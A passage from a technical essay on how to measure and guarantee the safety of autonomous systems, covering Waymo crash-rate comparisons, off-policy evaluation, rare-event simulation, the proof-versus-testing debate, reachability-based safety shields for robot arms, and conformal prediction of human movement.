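People also change their behavior. After months without an accident, a worker may start to reach past the moving arm instead of waiting for it to finish. If she spends six minutes an hour within its reach instead of two, and the risk per minute stays the same, her hourly risk triples even though the policy hasn't changed. The old record covers only the period when she was careful. A longer test doesn't solve this problem, because it gives workers more time to change their habits.

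### What driverless cars have shown so far

Driverless cars have now covered about the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table shows counts derived from its published figures. The 95 per cent intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts, with the human rate taken as exact.

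| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, so it matters more whether the comparison is fair. Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury, while human drivers don't report all of theirs to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent, instead of 82.

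The figure for serious injuries is less certain than its interval suggests. Waymo classifies these crashes using police reports, so it doesn't count any for which it hasn't obtained a report. The table includes only three such crashes, and three more would reduce the difference from 95 to about 90 per cent.

Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2024) found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes. The injury-crash estimate has barely changed since then, while the distance driven has grown 38-fold.

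The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers (95 per cent interval about 60 to 76 per cent, calculated as in the table). Injury crashes were 81 per cent rarer. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag reports that the researchers had only about 555,000 miles of data from the city. At the average human rate for the four cities, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one crash more or less could change the result completely.

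The average human driver may also be too low a standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than the whole driving population and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent car models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Waymo says it cannot reliably calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

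### What the driving record leaves open

Minor crashes are frequent, so their rate can be estimated first. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo considered 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board enough to detect moderate to large differences in low-severity events. Estimating the rate of serious injuries required many more miles. Even 271 million miles are too few for deaths, so Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for them.

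The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, none of them apparently the Waymo's fault. One happened in Dallas in August 2026, outside the period and cities covered by Waymo's comparison. If the other two are the only fatal crashes in the comparison's 271.3 million miles, the 95 per cent interval for the rate is about 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles. The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is well inside that interval, but it covers all American roads, including motorways, so the comparison is only a rough one.

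The number of additional miles needed depends on how safe the cars are. If their true death rate is a fifth of the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, they have an 87 per cent chance of showing that their rate is lower within about 580 million miles. If it is half the human rate, they need about 1.8 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance.

Waymo pools the crashes of all its software releases because each release has too few on its own. This makes the record less informative about the newest release. If an update made serious crashes ten times as frequent as they have been so far, the updated cars would still have a 58 per cent chance of driving their first 5 million miles without one.

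The results also apply only to places and conditions like those in the record. Both Waymo and IIHS leave out freeways. The cities in the Waymo comparison get hardly any snow, and Waymo's adjustment for location does not account for the time of day.

Crash counts can mislead without mileage. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the company also put more cars on the road. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, so it cannot measure whether the cars crash more or less often. If one type of crash falls less than the others, its share grows. In Waymo's figures, rear-end crashes with injuries are 48 per cent below the human rate, but they make up about 48 per cent of its injury crashes, compared with 17 per cent for human drivers.

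Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examines Waymo's accounts of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not approved for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. After more than two minutes, a driver who tried to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

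Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, so it would leave this crash out even if it included freeways. The rule is reasonable, since police data on human drivers have the same gap. But a driverless car that often stops in unexpected places could cause more of these crashes than people do, and the comparison would not show the difference.

A low average can also hide a high risk for a small group. Suppose human drivers injure 1,000 people, ten of them in wheelchairs, and driverless cars injure 200 people over the same distance, 20 of them in wheelchairs. Total injuries have fallen by 80 per cent, but the risk to wheelchair users has doubled. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Phil Koopman, 2025), a contribution to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that such concentrations of risk affect whether people accept the cars, as do negligent driving and behaviour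 that undermines trust. More miles make the average more precise, but someone still has to check the risk to each group separately.

### Estimating the risk of a policy before using it

*Off-policy evaluation* lets a manufacturer estimate the risk of a new policy before running it near people, using data that an older policy has collected. The basic technique, *importance weighting*, gives a recorded run more weight if the new policy would produce it more often than the old one did.

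Let b(a|s) be the probability that the old policy chooses action a in state s, and π(a|s) the same probability for the new policy. The probability of a whole run is the product of the policy's choices and the world's responses to them. If the world responds in the same way under both policies, its part cancels when we divide one probability by the other. The weight of run i is therefore

w_i = product over all steps t of π(a_t|s_t) / b(a_t|s_t)

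Let h_i be 1 if run i contained a harm event and 0 otherwise. The estimated risk of the new policy is the average of w_i × h_i over all n recorded runs. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how the worker or the arm's surroundings behave.

Suppose an arm can approach a handover fast or slowly. The old policy chose the fast approach at random in 20 per cent of cases, and the new policy would choose it in 60 per cent. The log contains 1,000 handovers:

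| Approach | Handovers | Harmful contacts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 200 | 10 | 0.6/0.2 = 3 |
| Slow | 800 | 8 | 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 |

The old policy caused 18 harmful contacts, a risk of 1.8 per cent. Weighting 10 of those contacts by 3 and the other 8 by 0.5 gives an estimated risk for the new policy of (10 × 3 + 8 × 0.5)/1,000, or 3.4 per cent. The manufacturer can therefore reject the new policy without trying it on anyone.

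The estimate is less precise than a direct test. Most of it comes from ten contacts with a weight of 3, so its standard error is about 0.95 percentage points. About 360 handovers with the new policy would have given the same precision. The method also works only if the old policy sometimes took the actions being evaluated. If the arm never approached fast under the old policy, the log contains no information about fast approaches, and the estimate can be zero even when the new policy is very dangerous.

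For a safety decision, an upper bound on the risk is more useful than an estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the weighted values (here 0 to 3), gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 15 per cent for the new policy. An empirical Bernstein bound also uses the variance in the data, which lowers the bound to 8.6 per cent. Both bounds hold for any distribution within that range, which is why they are far above the estimate of 3.4 per cent.

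*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) develops a tighter Bernstein-type bound on a policy's expected return. A few runs with enormous weights can make such a bound useless, so the method caps weighted returns at a threshold. If returns are never negative, capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a valid lower bound on the true expected return. Capping would be unsafe in an upper bound on harm, because it would remove part of the risk from the calculation. A designer can instead score each safe run as 1 and each unsafe run as 0, then calculate a lower bound on the share of safe runs.

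*Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva, Barto and colleagues, 2019) builds this kind of test into learning. The user defines a limit on undesirable behaviour and chooses δ, the acceptable probability of approving a solution that violates it. The algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a candidate policy and another to calculate a high-confidence bound on its behaviour. If the candidate fails the test, the algorithm returns no solution, so the old policy can stay in place. One of the paper's examples is insulin dosing for simulated diabetes patients, with a limit on dangerously low blood sugar.

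The probability δ applies to each use of the algorithm. If a factory searches for a new policy every week with δ = 5 per cent, it could make up to 2.6 wrong approvals a year on average. To keep the chance of any wrong approval in a year below about 5 per cent, the factory could use the union bound and set δ to about 0.1 per cent each week, but it would then need more data for each decision.

### Why long runs are so hard to evaluate

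A handover with a single choice is an easy case, because in a longer run the weights of all the choices multiply. Suppose the arm chooses between fast and slow at every step, with the same probabilities as before. The average squared weight of one step is 0.2 × 3² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 2. For a whole run of ten independent choices, the average squared weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and for twenty it is about a million.

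The number of useful runs is roughly the number of recorded runs divided by the average squared weight. A million recorded ten-step runs are therefore worth about 1,000 runs with the new policy, and a million twenty-step runs are worth about one. A 30-second handover contains 150 actions, for which the average squared weight is above 10⁴⁵. Almost all the recorded runs have a weight near zero, and the estimate depends on rare runs that the log probably doesn't contain.

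Small policy updates are much easier to evaluate. If the new policy chooses the fast approach in 22 per cent of cases instead of 20, the average squared weight is 1.0025 per step and about 1.45 over 150 steps. A cautious manufacturer could therefore change a policy gradually and collect new data after every change.

Another option is to weight states instead of whole runs. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) estimates how much more often the new policy would visit each state than the old one did, which avoids multiplying together the weights of every step. This method requires a complete state, so at a workbench the state would have to include the worker's intentions.

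Even a perfect calculation assumes that people respond to the new policy as they did to the old one. The log may show how a worker reacts to an occasional, unexpected fast approach. Once most approaches are fast, she may pull her hand back earlier or stop working near the arm. The log cannot show which she will do, because it predates the change.

### Simulators that look for rare failures

A simulator can produce dangerous situations much more often than they occur in reality. Suppose a worker suddenly reaches across the arm in one handover out of 10,000. The designer can include the sudden reach in half of the simulated runs and give each of those runs a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 1,000 runs then contain five collisions, all after a sudden reach, the estimated risk is 5 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in a million per handover. Ordinary simulation would need about 5 million runs to produce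 five collisions.

This result depends partly on a figure from outside the simulator, that workers reach across the arm in one handover out of 10,000. If they actually do so in one out of 1,000, the risk is ten times as high. No number of runs can reveal a danger that the simulator leaves out, such as a worker ducking under the arm to pick up a screw.

*TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator that searches for unknown dangers and estimates crash rates. In about 6,000 test runs, the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the rate for an average human driver. This high rate alone can't confirm that the simulator can estimate crash rates, although the researchers see it as confirmation, because it could come from a poor planner, unrealistically difficult traffic, or both. A comparison with the same planner's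 crash rate on real roads would be stronger evidence. The test also gave the planner perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so it excluded crashes caused by perception errors.

Simulation can also provide evidence about events too rare to count on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each simulation with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars could prevent many deaths of the kinds that human drivers cause. The simulations cannot measure how many new kinds of fatal crash the cars might cause, such as a collision behind a car that stops in a freeway lane.

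### The case for demanding proof

Some researchers argue that, because testing has limits, developers should have to prove their systems safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) would have developers supply a model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

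The argument for proof is most convincing for events that tests cannot cover. Engineers can prove that a checking layer like the one in *Human-Robot Gym* stops a robot arm in time for every combination of positions and speeds in the model, including those that no test would produce. The proof takes no longer when the permitted failure rate is one in a billion than when it is one in a hundred.

A proof that concerns only the checking layer, and makes no assumptions about the policy behind it, also remains valid however often the manufacturer updates the policy through learning. Testing would have to start again after each update, unless the manufacturer could show that the update made no difference.

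Waiting for accidents may also be unacceptable. Waymo's record is convincing because its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles among people, who bore the risk while the company collected the evidence. If a single failure could cause irreparable harm on a large scale, nobody could responsibly collect such a record.

### What a proof leaves for testing

Critics object that the proof covers the model, while people get hurt in the world. Dickson (2024) makes this case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, where he argues that the physical world is too complex to model well enough for strong guarantees. The objection can be written as an inequality. If H is the harm event and A means that all assumptions hold, then

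P(H) ≤ P(H and A) + P(not A)

A proof can make the first term zero, but the second term remains and can be large. If the camera overlooks a worker's forearm once in 1,000 hours, the inequality only shows that the arm's risk is at most 0.001 per hour, a thousand times the limit of 10⁻⁶. The manufacturer would again need 3 million hours of testing to show by testing alone that the camera fails less than once in a million hours.

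Advocates can answer that assumptions are often easier to test than harm. A vision system misses a forearm much more often than someone is injured, so engineers can measure the miss rate in days instead of centuries. They can then estimate separately how often a miss leads to harm. The vision-based estimate by Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) uses this approach to support a claim below 10⁻⁶ without 3 million hours of operation.

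The critics still have a point, because Thumm and colleagues estimated the second factor in a simulation, and real workers may spend more time near the robot than the simulated person did. Splitting the risk into factors makes each one easier to examine, but someone has to justify every factor and how they are combined. Butler and Finelli's warning about assuming that failures are independent applies here too. If a camera is most likely to miss a forearm when the worker is bending close to the arm, an estimate that treats the two events as unrelated will be too low.

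Another objection to proofs is that the specification may leave out some harms. Even if an engineer had correctly proved that the Waymo near the Golden Gate Bridge could always stop without hitting anything, and the car had behaved as specified, the pickup truck would still have gone through the railing. But tests also need a definition of harm, and Waymo's comparison of crash rates leaves out this same crash. An explicit specification at least lets other people see what is missing and correct it.

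The critics' best practical argument is that waiting for proof can cause harm. Nobody has proved that a driverless car is safe in city traffic, but the records contain strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers where they operate. If regulators had demanded a complete proof first, people would have been hurt in crashes that the cars avoided. Waymo also cites a RAND study that found early deployment could prevent more harm than waiting for a much better system.

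An advocate of proof can accept this for driverless cars but reject it as a general rule. Human driving provides a known risk for comparison, and Waymo could begin with trained operators on board. Waymo also does not rely on the crash record to approve new software. It assesses each release against safety criteria beforehand, then uses the record to check whether the assessment works.

Engineers can measure a robot arm's braking distance thousands of times, so a proof that uses this distance rests on solid evidence, and no feasible test could replace the proof. They have much less evidence about what a worker at the same workbench will do next. The most cautious response is to assume nothing about the worker's intentions and require that the arm could stop in time for any movement a human body can make.

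## What can be guaranteed if people may move in any possible way?

A worker may be about to pick up a screw, turn round or faint, but in each case her hand needs time to reach the robot arm. The strictest guarantees rely on this physical limit and require the arm to stop before her hand could reach it.

### One cycle of SARA shield

The checking layer in *Human-Robot Gym* is called SARA shield. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, developed the underlying method for a simulated arm with six joints. While the policy chooses a new target about five times a second, the shield runs 250 times, and each cycle of 4 milliseconds has four steps:

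1. The shield plans the next 4 milliseconds of the movement that the policy wants, followed by braking to a full stop along the same path.
2. It computes the arm's *reachable set*, which contains every place that any part of the arm could occupy before it stands still.
3. It computes the person's reachable set for the same period, from the measured positions of her joints and the highest speed at which a body part is assumed to move.
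4. If the two sets don't meet, the arm carries out the planned 4 milliseconds. If they do, the arm continues the last verified plan, which means that it brakes.

The next cycle uses new measurements, so an arm that has started to brake can speed up again as soon as a new plan passes.

Exact reachable sets are generally impossible to compute, so the shield uses simpler shapes guaranteed to contain them. These are mostly capsules, which are cylinders with a half-sphere at each end. Shapes that are too large cause unnecessary stops, but they never let an unsafe plan pass. A check takes about half a millisecond on a laptop.

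The arm brakes much harder than it normally accelerates. With the limits that Thumm and Althoff chose, a joint at its top speed can stop in about 0.23 seconds. At the gentler rate used for ordinary movements, it would need more than 1.1 seconds, during which the person could move five times as far.

### Why the guarantee has no time limit

Each check covers only the fraction of a second until the arm stands still. Thumm and Althoff extend the guarantee to an unlimited horizon by induction: they prove that the arm is safe at the start and that, if it is safe at one moment, it is also safe at the next. Here, "safe" means that the arm has a stop available that the shield has verified against everything the person could do before the arm stands still.

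At the start, the arm is standing still, so it only has to stay there. Suppose it has a verified stop at some later moment, when the shield checks a new plan. If the plan passes, the arm takes one step and can then use the stop at the end of the new plan. If the plan fails, the arm follows the old stop, and the rest of that stop is still available 4 milliseconds later. The arm has a verified stop in both cases, so it will have one at every later moment.

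The stop that the shield verified earlier remains valid even though the person has since moved, because the check allowed for every movement she could make. As long as the assumptions hold, the risk is zero at each step and therefore over the whole shift, so small risks don't add up as they did in the earlier examples.

A person can still walk into an arm that has stopped, which happened in about 10 per cent of the episodes in one of Thumm and Althoff's simulations.

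### How far a hand can get in 0.3 seconds

Thumm and Althoff assume that no human joint moves faster than 2 metres per second, a limit they take from ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safeguards around machines. If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, a hand can travel up to

2 m/s × 0.3 s = 0.6 m

in any direction. The hand's reachable set is a ball with a radius of 0.6 metres and a volume of about 0.9 cubic metres.

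Real sensors make the ball larger. If the measured position can be wrong by 2 centimetres and arrives 50 milliseconds late, the radius is

0.02 m + 2 m/s × (0.05 s + 0.3 s) = 0.72 m

The arm also moves while it brakes. If the gripper approaches the hand at 1 metre per second and slows down evenly, it covers another 15 centimetres, so it must start braking when the hand is about 87 centimetres away. At half the speed with the same brakes, it stops in half the time and can come within about 46 centimetres of the hand before braking. An arm under such a shield can therefore work close to people only if it moves slowly.

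The assumed speed has a large effect on the volume. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* gives a limit of 1.6 metres per second, citing the same standard. Over 0.3 seconds, this lower speed reduces the radius from 60 to 48 centimetres and roughly halves the volume.

### Allowing contact below the injury limit

An arm that must stand still before any possible contact will often stop when someone works beside it. The general framework, which *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* accepted for publication in 2026, lets the arm keep moving if a collision would be too weak to injure anyone. For every part of the arm, every body part and every short interval of the plan, the shield requires that

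the reachable sets do not meet, or E < E_max

E is the kinetic energy the arm could bring into the contact, and E_max is the limit for that body part, tool and type of contact. For a tool with an edge, the framework allows 0.375 joules in a free contact with the hand but only 0.02 joules if the hand could be trapped. If the arm's effective mass at the contact point is 4.26 kilograms, as in one of the experiments, these limits correspond to speeds of about 42 and 10 centimetres per second.

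The shield therefore tries to rule out trapping. It can do so if the person's reachable set doesn't touch the table, if the gap between arm and table stays wider than the body part, or if every point on that part of the arm is moving away from the table's surfaces. If two hands could lie on top of each other, the shield treats them as one thicker body part.

To measure how much work the arm can still do, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, including stacking blocks and driving screws. They then simulated a pick-and-place movement in the same space under different safety methods. The table shows how much of its path an arm with a blunt tool completed, compared with an arm with no safety method.

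| Method | Path completed | Proven safe under the framework's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop before any possible contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by effective mass, assuming people stand still | 83.4% | No |
| Limit energy, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% | Yes |
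| Limit energy according to the type of contact | 92.6% | Yes |

A fixed speed limit of 0.25 metres per second does not guarantee safety because it does not account for the tool. At that speed, the arm, with an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms, has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy, more than six times the limit for an edge that traps a hand.

The people in the recordings worked beside a stationary robot, so they had no reason to avoid it. A trial with a real moving arm gave similar results, with 93.7 per cent for the new framework and 55.9 per cent for stopping before any contact. But all these figures come from one type of arm, and the simulation used only one robot path, so other tasks could give quite different results.

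In the force tests where every contact stayed within its limit, the researchers entered the position of the imaginary body part by hand, so these tests covered the energy limit but not the system that locates people. For free contacts, they let the arm hit a pendulum and calculated the energy from the height of its swing. The calculated energy was always below the limit, but it leaves out energy lost in the impact, some of which could damage tissue in a collision with a person.

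In one respect, the contact version allows for less human movement than the version that always stops, because it assumes that people don't actively move into a hurtful contact. Slowing the robot arm can't remove the kinetic energy of a person's moving hand. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms moving at 1.6 metres per second has about 0.77 joules, more than the 0.49 joules the framework allows for a blunt contact.

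### Control barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

*SHARP* (2021) describes a shield as a *safe set* of states together with a *safe policy* that keeps the robot in this set whatever the person does. In SARA shield, the safe set contains the states in which the arm has a verified stop, and the safe policy is to brake. Control engineers have other ways to construct the set and policy.

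A *control barrier function* h(x) is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In every state x, the robot may choose only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

whatever the person does. The constant α determines how quickly the robot may approach the edge. The closer it gets, the more slowly h may fall, so h never drops below zero.

Suppose h is the gap in metres between a gripper and a hand, beyond some minimum distance, and α is 4 per second. The hand can close the gap at up to 2 metres per second and the gripper approaches at speed v, so h falls by at most v + 2 metres per second. The condition becomes v ≤ 4h − 2. When h is 1 metre, the gripper may approach at 2 metres per second, and when h is half a metre, it must stop. Below that it must retreat, and when h reaches zero it must retreat as fast as the hand can approach. An arm bolted to a bench can't do that for long, so this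 h doesn't provide a guarantee. The designer needs a function that always leaves the robot a permitted action, for example one that includes the braking distance and counts a stationary arm as safe. Finding one can be difficult for a complicated robot.

If the policy proposes a forbidden action, a safety filter typically replaces it with the closest permitted one. This can be smoother than braking to a stop, but the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Thumm and Althoff criticise OptLayer, an earlier safety layer that also looks for the closest safe action, because its guarantee holds only if the optimiser finds an exact solution in time.

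*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* calculates the safe set instead of requiring the designer to guess a suitable function. It treats the situation as a game in which the robot tries to avoid a collision and the person tries to cause one. Let g(x) be the distance from a collision in state x, with negative values if robot and person overlap. If both play as well as possible, the smallest distance that will ever occur is

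V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

where u is the robot's action, w is the person's movement and f gives the next state. A computer can start with V = g and apply the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. The safe set consists of the states with V above zero, and the safe policy chooses the action u with the highest value. *SHARP* uses this method for its shield.

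No other method can find a larger safe set for the same model, so the robot intervenes only when it must. But finding this set takes a lot of computation. With 100 values for each quantity, a problem with four quantities has 100 million states. An arm with six joints, each with an angle and a speed, has 10²⁴ states before we add the person. SARA shield avoids this computation by checking one plan at a time, so it sometimes brakes when the arm could have avoided the person by swerving.

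### Learning behind a shield

In *reinforcement learning*, a program improves its policy by trial and error, guided by rewards. It has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad, which is unacceptable if a bad action can break someone's wrist. Because the shield's proof makes no assumptions about the policy, a learner can try any action behind the shield. The learner in Thumm and Althoff's experiments chose its first 5,000 actions at random.

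They trained the arm with and without the shield, for 6,000 simulated episodes each. In one experiment, with the target in a random place, the unprotected arm had a dangerous collision in about 20 per cent of episodes and the shielded arm had none. Both eventually reached the target in about 65 per cent of episodes, although the unprotected arm learned slightly faster. Most of the shielded arm's other episodes ran out of time, usually because the person was blocking the way.

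In another experiment, the person always stood on the shortest route to the target. The unshielded arm hit the person in almost every episode during the first half of training. Each collision ended the episode, so the learner seldom found out what happened after passing the person, and it never learned to reach the target reliably. The shielded arm learned to go around the person. A shield can therefore help a learner by keeping it in situations it can still learn from.

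The person in these simulations repeated a single recorded movement, with small changes in position and timing, and didn't react to the robot. The guarantee covers any movement within the speed limit, so this doesn't weaken it, but it does limit what we can infer about real workplaces from the success rates.

A shield also changes what the policy learns. Thumm and Althoff's algorithm stores each action that the policy proposes together with what actually happened. If the policy sends the arm towards the worker's face and the shield stops it, the learner records a short delay. The learner loses one point for every step before the arm reaches the target, so training discourages delays but not dangerous actions that cause no delay. If someone later removed the shield, the policy could be very dangerous, even though it had never injured anyone during training.

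Checking more often makes the shield less restrictive. If the shield had to check a whole 200-millisecond action plus a 300-millisecond stop at once, the hand could travel 1 metre in that time. Checking every 4 milliseconds reduces this distance to about 61 centimetres. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this design for any robot that can, from any state, reach a state where it remains safe.

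### Why robots freeze in crowds

At a workbench, a strict guarantee slows the arm's work. Even with the shield that stops it as late as possible, the arm completed only 59 per cent of its path. In a crowd, a mobile robot may not be able to move at all, because the reachable sets of many people together can cover the whole floor.

Suppose people stand at random in a hall, with 0.55 people per square metre, and each can move at 2 metres per second. A round robot with a radius of 30 centimetres can be sure to stop in time only if nobody is closer than 30 centimetres plus the distance they can cover while it brakes. If the robot needs 1 second to stop, only about 0.01 per cent of the floor meets this condition. The share rises to 25 per cent if it can stop in 0.3 seconds, and to 65 per cent if it can stop in 0.1 seconds. The robot can therefore often avoid a complete freeze by moving very slowly,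 which shortens its stopping time, but Sun and colleagues consider such overcautious movement part of the freezing problem.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) names overly conservative predictions as one cause of freezing. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect predictions of each person's path would not solve the problem. When several people walk towards a robot shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, although they would probably make room if the robot kept going. A robot that doesn't account for this has to go all the way around them, and in one of Trautman's trials such a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of the way.

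Trautman tested this explanation in 488 runs in a university dining hall at busy times. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) reports that a planner that modelled people as cooperating did about as well as human operators at densities of almost 0.8 people per square metre. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A robot that is too cautious about people's movements can therefore be less safe as well as slower, if it takes long detours instead of stopping.

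A robot that relies on cooperation gives up the strict guarantee, because most people will step aside but someone looking at their phone may not. A designer can put a shield behind the cooperative planner that stops the robot if no gap opens. This restores the guarantee but also brings back many of the stops that the planner was supposed to avoid. To reduce these stops without giving up guarantees altogether, the designer can replace the worst-case assumption with a model learned from how people actually move.

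### When the assumptions fail

Even the strictest guarantee doesn't cover every human movement. Someone who throws a punch or loses their balance can easily exceed the limit of 2 metres per second. At twice that speed, a hand covers 1.2 metres in the 0.3 seconds the robot arm takes to stop, so the hand could reach the arm while the arm is still moving. Thumm and colleagues excluded recordings with movements above 2 metres per second from their vision-based study, so the results can't show how often people exceed the limit.

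The proof also requires the sensors to detect every person and measure their position within a known error and delay. Thumm and colleagues tested the 2-metres-per-second model with positions estimated from two cameras. In about 0.3 per cent of the predictions, at least one joint was outside its calculated reachable set. Because they had excluded faster movements, the errors must have come from the estimated starting positions. None of these errors led to a dangerous failure in the study's simulated placements, but this is statistical evidence about the cameras rather than a proof.

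The shield also needs an accurate stopping time for the arm. A worn brake or an unexpectedly heavy part in the gripper can lengthen that time. If the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop instead of 0.3, a hand can travel 20 centimetres further than the shield allows for.

Finally, standing still has to be safe. For a car on a freeway, stopping can be the most dangerous thing to do. Standing still is also unsafe if the arm has trapped a hand and keeps pressing. The general framework limits the force of the initial impact, but the arm needs a separate reaction to release the pressure. In the experiments, a force sensor triggered this reaction within 100 milliseconds.

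A two-legged robot has an even more basic problem. It has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so it falls if an emergency stop cuts the power. A robot weighing 60 kilograms with its centre of mass 90 centimetres above the floor releases about 530 joules when it falls, around a thousand times the framework's limit for a blunt contact with a hand. The induction argument could still work with a different safe state, such as kneeling, if the robot could reach that state from every point in its stride. If kneeling takes 2 seconds, a person can cover 4 metres in that time, so the robot could walk only where nobody is within that distance. The general framework leaves humanoid robots to future work, and standards for two-legged robots have to address the same problem.

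## What can be guaranteed from data on how people behave?

A shield that allows for every possible movement treats a worker reading a label as if she might lunge at the robot arm. Her hand could travel 60 centimetres in any direction in 0.3 seconds, but it rarely does. Recordings of people at work show how far and where hands usually move, and a designer who uses this data can let the arm work closer to people. But the guarantee then includes a small probability of failure, and it holds only for people who move like those recorded.

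### Turning past errors into a radius

Suppose a program predicts where the worker's hand will be in 0.3 seconds. The designer runs it on 99 recorded movements that were not used to train it, and measures each prediction's error in centimetres. She wants a region that contains the hand 95 per cent of the time, so she takes the 95th smallest of the 99 errors. If that error is 14 centimetres, the region is a ball with a radius of 14 centimetres around each new prediction, and the robot arm stays out of it.

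This method is *conformal prediction*. The ball is a prediction set, the 99 recorded movements are the calibration cases, and *coverage* is the probability that the set contains the true outcome. The coverage is 95 per cent if the next movement is no different in kind from the old ones. Its error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, counting the 99 old ones and its own. It therefore has a 95 per cent probability of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it can't be larger than the 95th smallest of the old errors.

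With n calibration cases and a permitted failure probability of δ, the radius is the p-th smallest error, where

p = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

The argument holds regardless of how the program predicts or how its errors are distributed. A poor predictor gets a larger ball with the same coverage. The argument does require *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the old cases and the new one would not change their joint probability. Independent recordings of the same workforce doing the same job meet this condition, but recordings made before someone moved the camera are not exchangeable with those made after.

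High coverage needs a lot of data, because p cannot be larger than n. Coverage of 95 per cent needs at least 19 cases. Coverage of 99.99 per cent needs at least 9,999, and with exactly 9,999 the radius is the largest error among them. With 9,998 cases, p would still be 9,999, so only a ball of infinite size would guarantee that coverage.

The 95 per cent is also an average over possible calibration samples. About one in twenty designers who use 99 cases will get a radius that covers less than 91 per cent of future movements. By the rule of three, a designer needs about 30,000 independent cases, instead of 9,999, to be 95 per cent confident that the largest error covers at least 99.99 per cent of future cases.

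### Why seven minutes of video are not 9,999 cases

A camera that takes 25 pictures a second produces 9,999 frames in less than seven minutes, but these frames are not exchangeable. If the program misjudges the worker's hand in one frame, it will probably misjudge it in the next, and the whole recording may contain only one reach across the bench. If errors stay similar for about a second, the recording amounts to roughly 400 independent cases, which support a coverage of at most 99.75 per cent. More hours of the same worker would reveal more about her habits but little about her colleagues.

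The vision-based study by Thumm and colleagues had to deal with this overlap. Their program predicts from the last 50 frames, so two consecutive predictions share 49 of them. To allow for this when they estimate how often predictions fail, they divide the number of test cases by

L = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

where ρ₁ is the correlation between failures one frame apart, ρ₂ between failures two frames apart, and so on. They divide by two again because the data set contains two interleaved copies of every movement. The discount applies only to the test, though. When they choose the radii, they count every overlapping case in full.

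### Planning around the prediction sets

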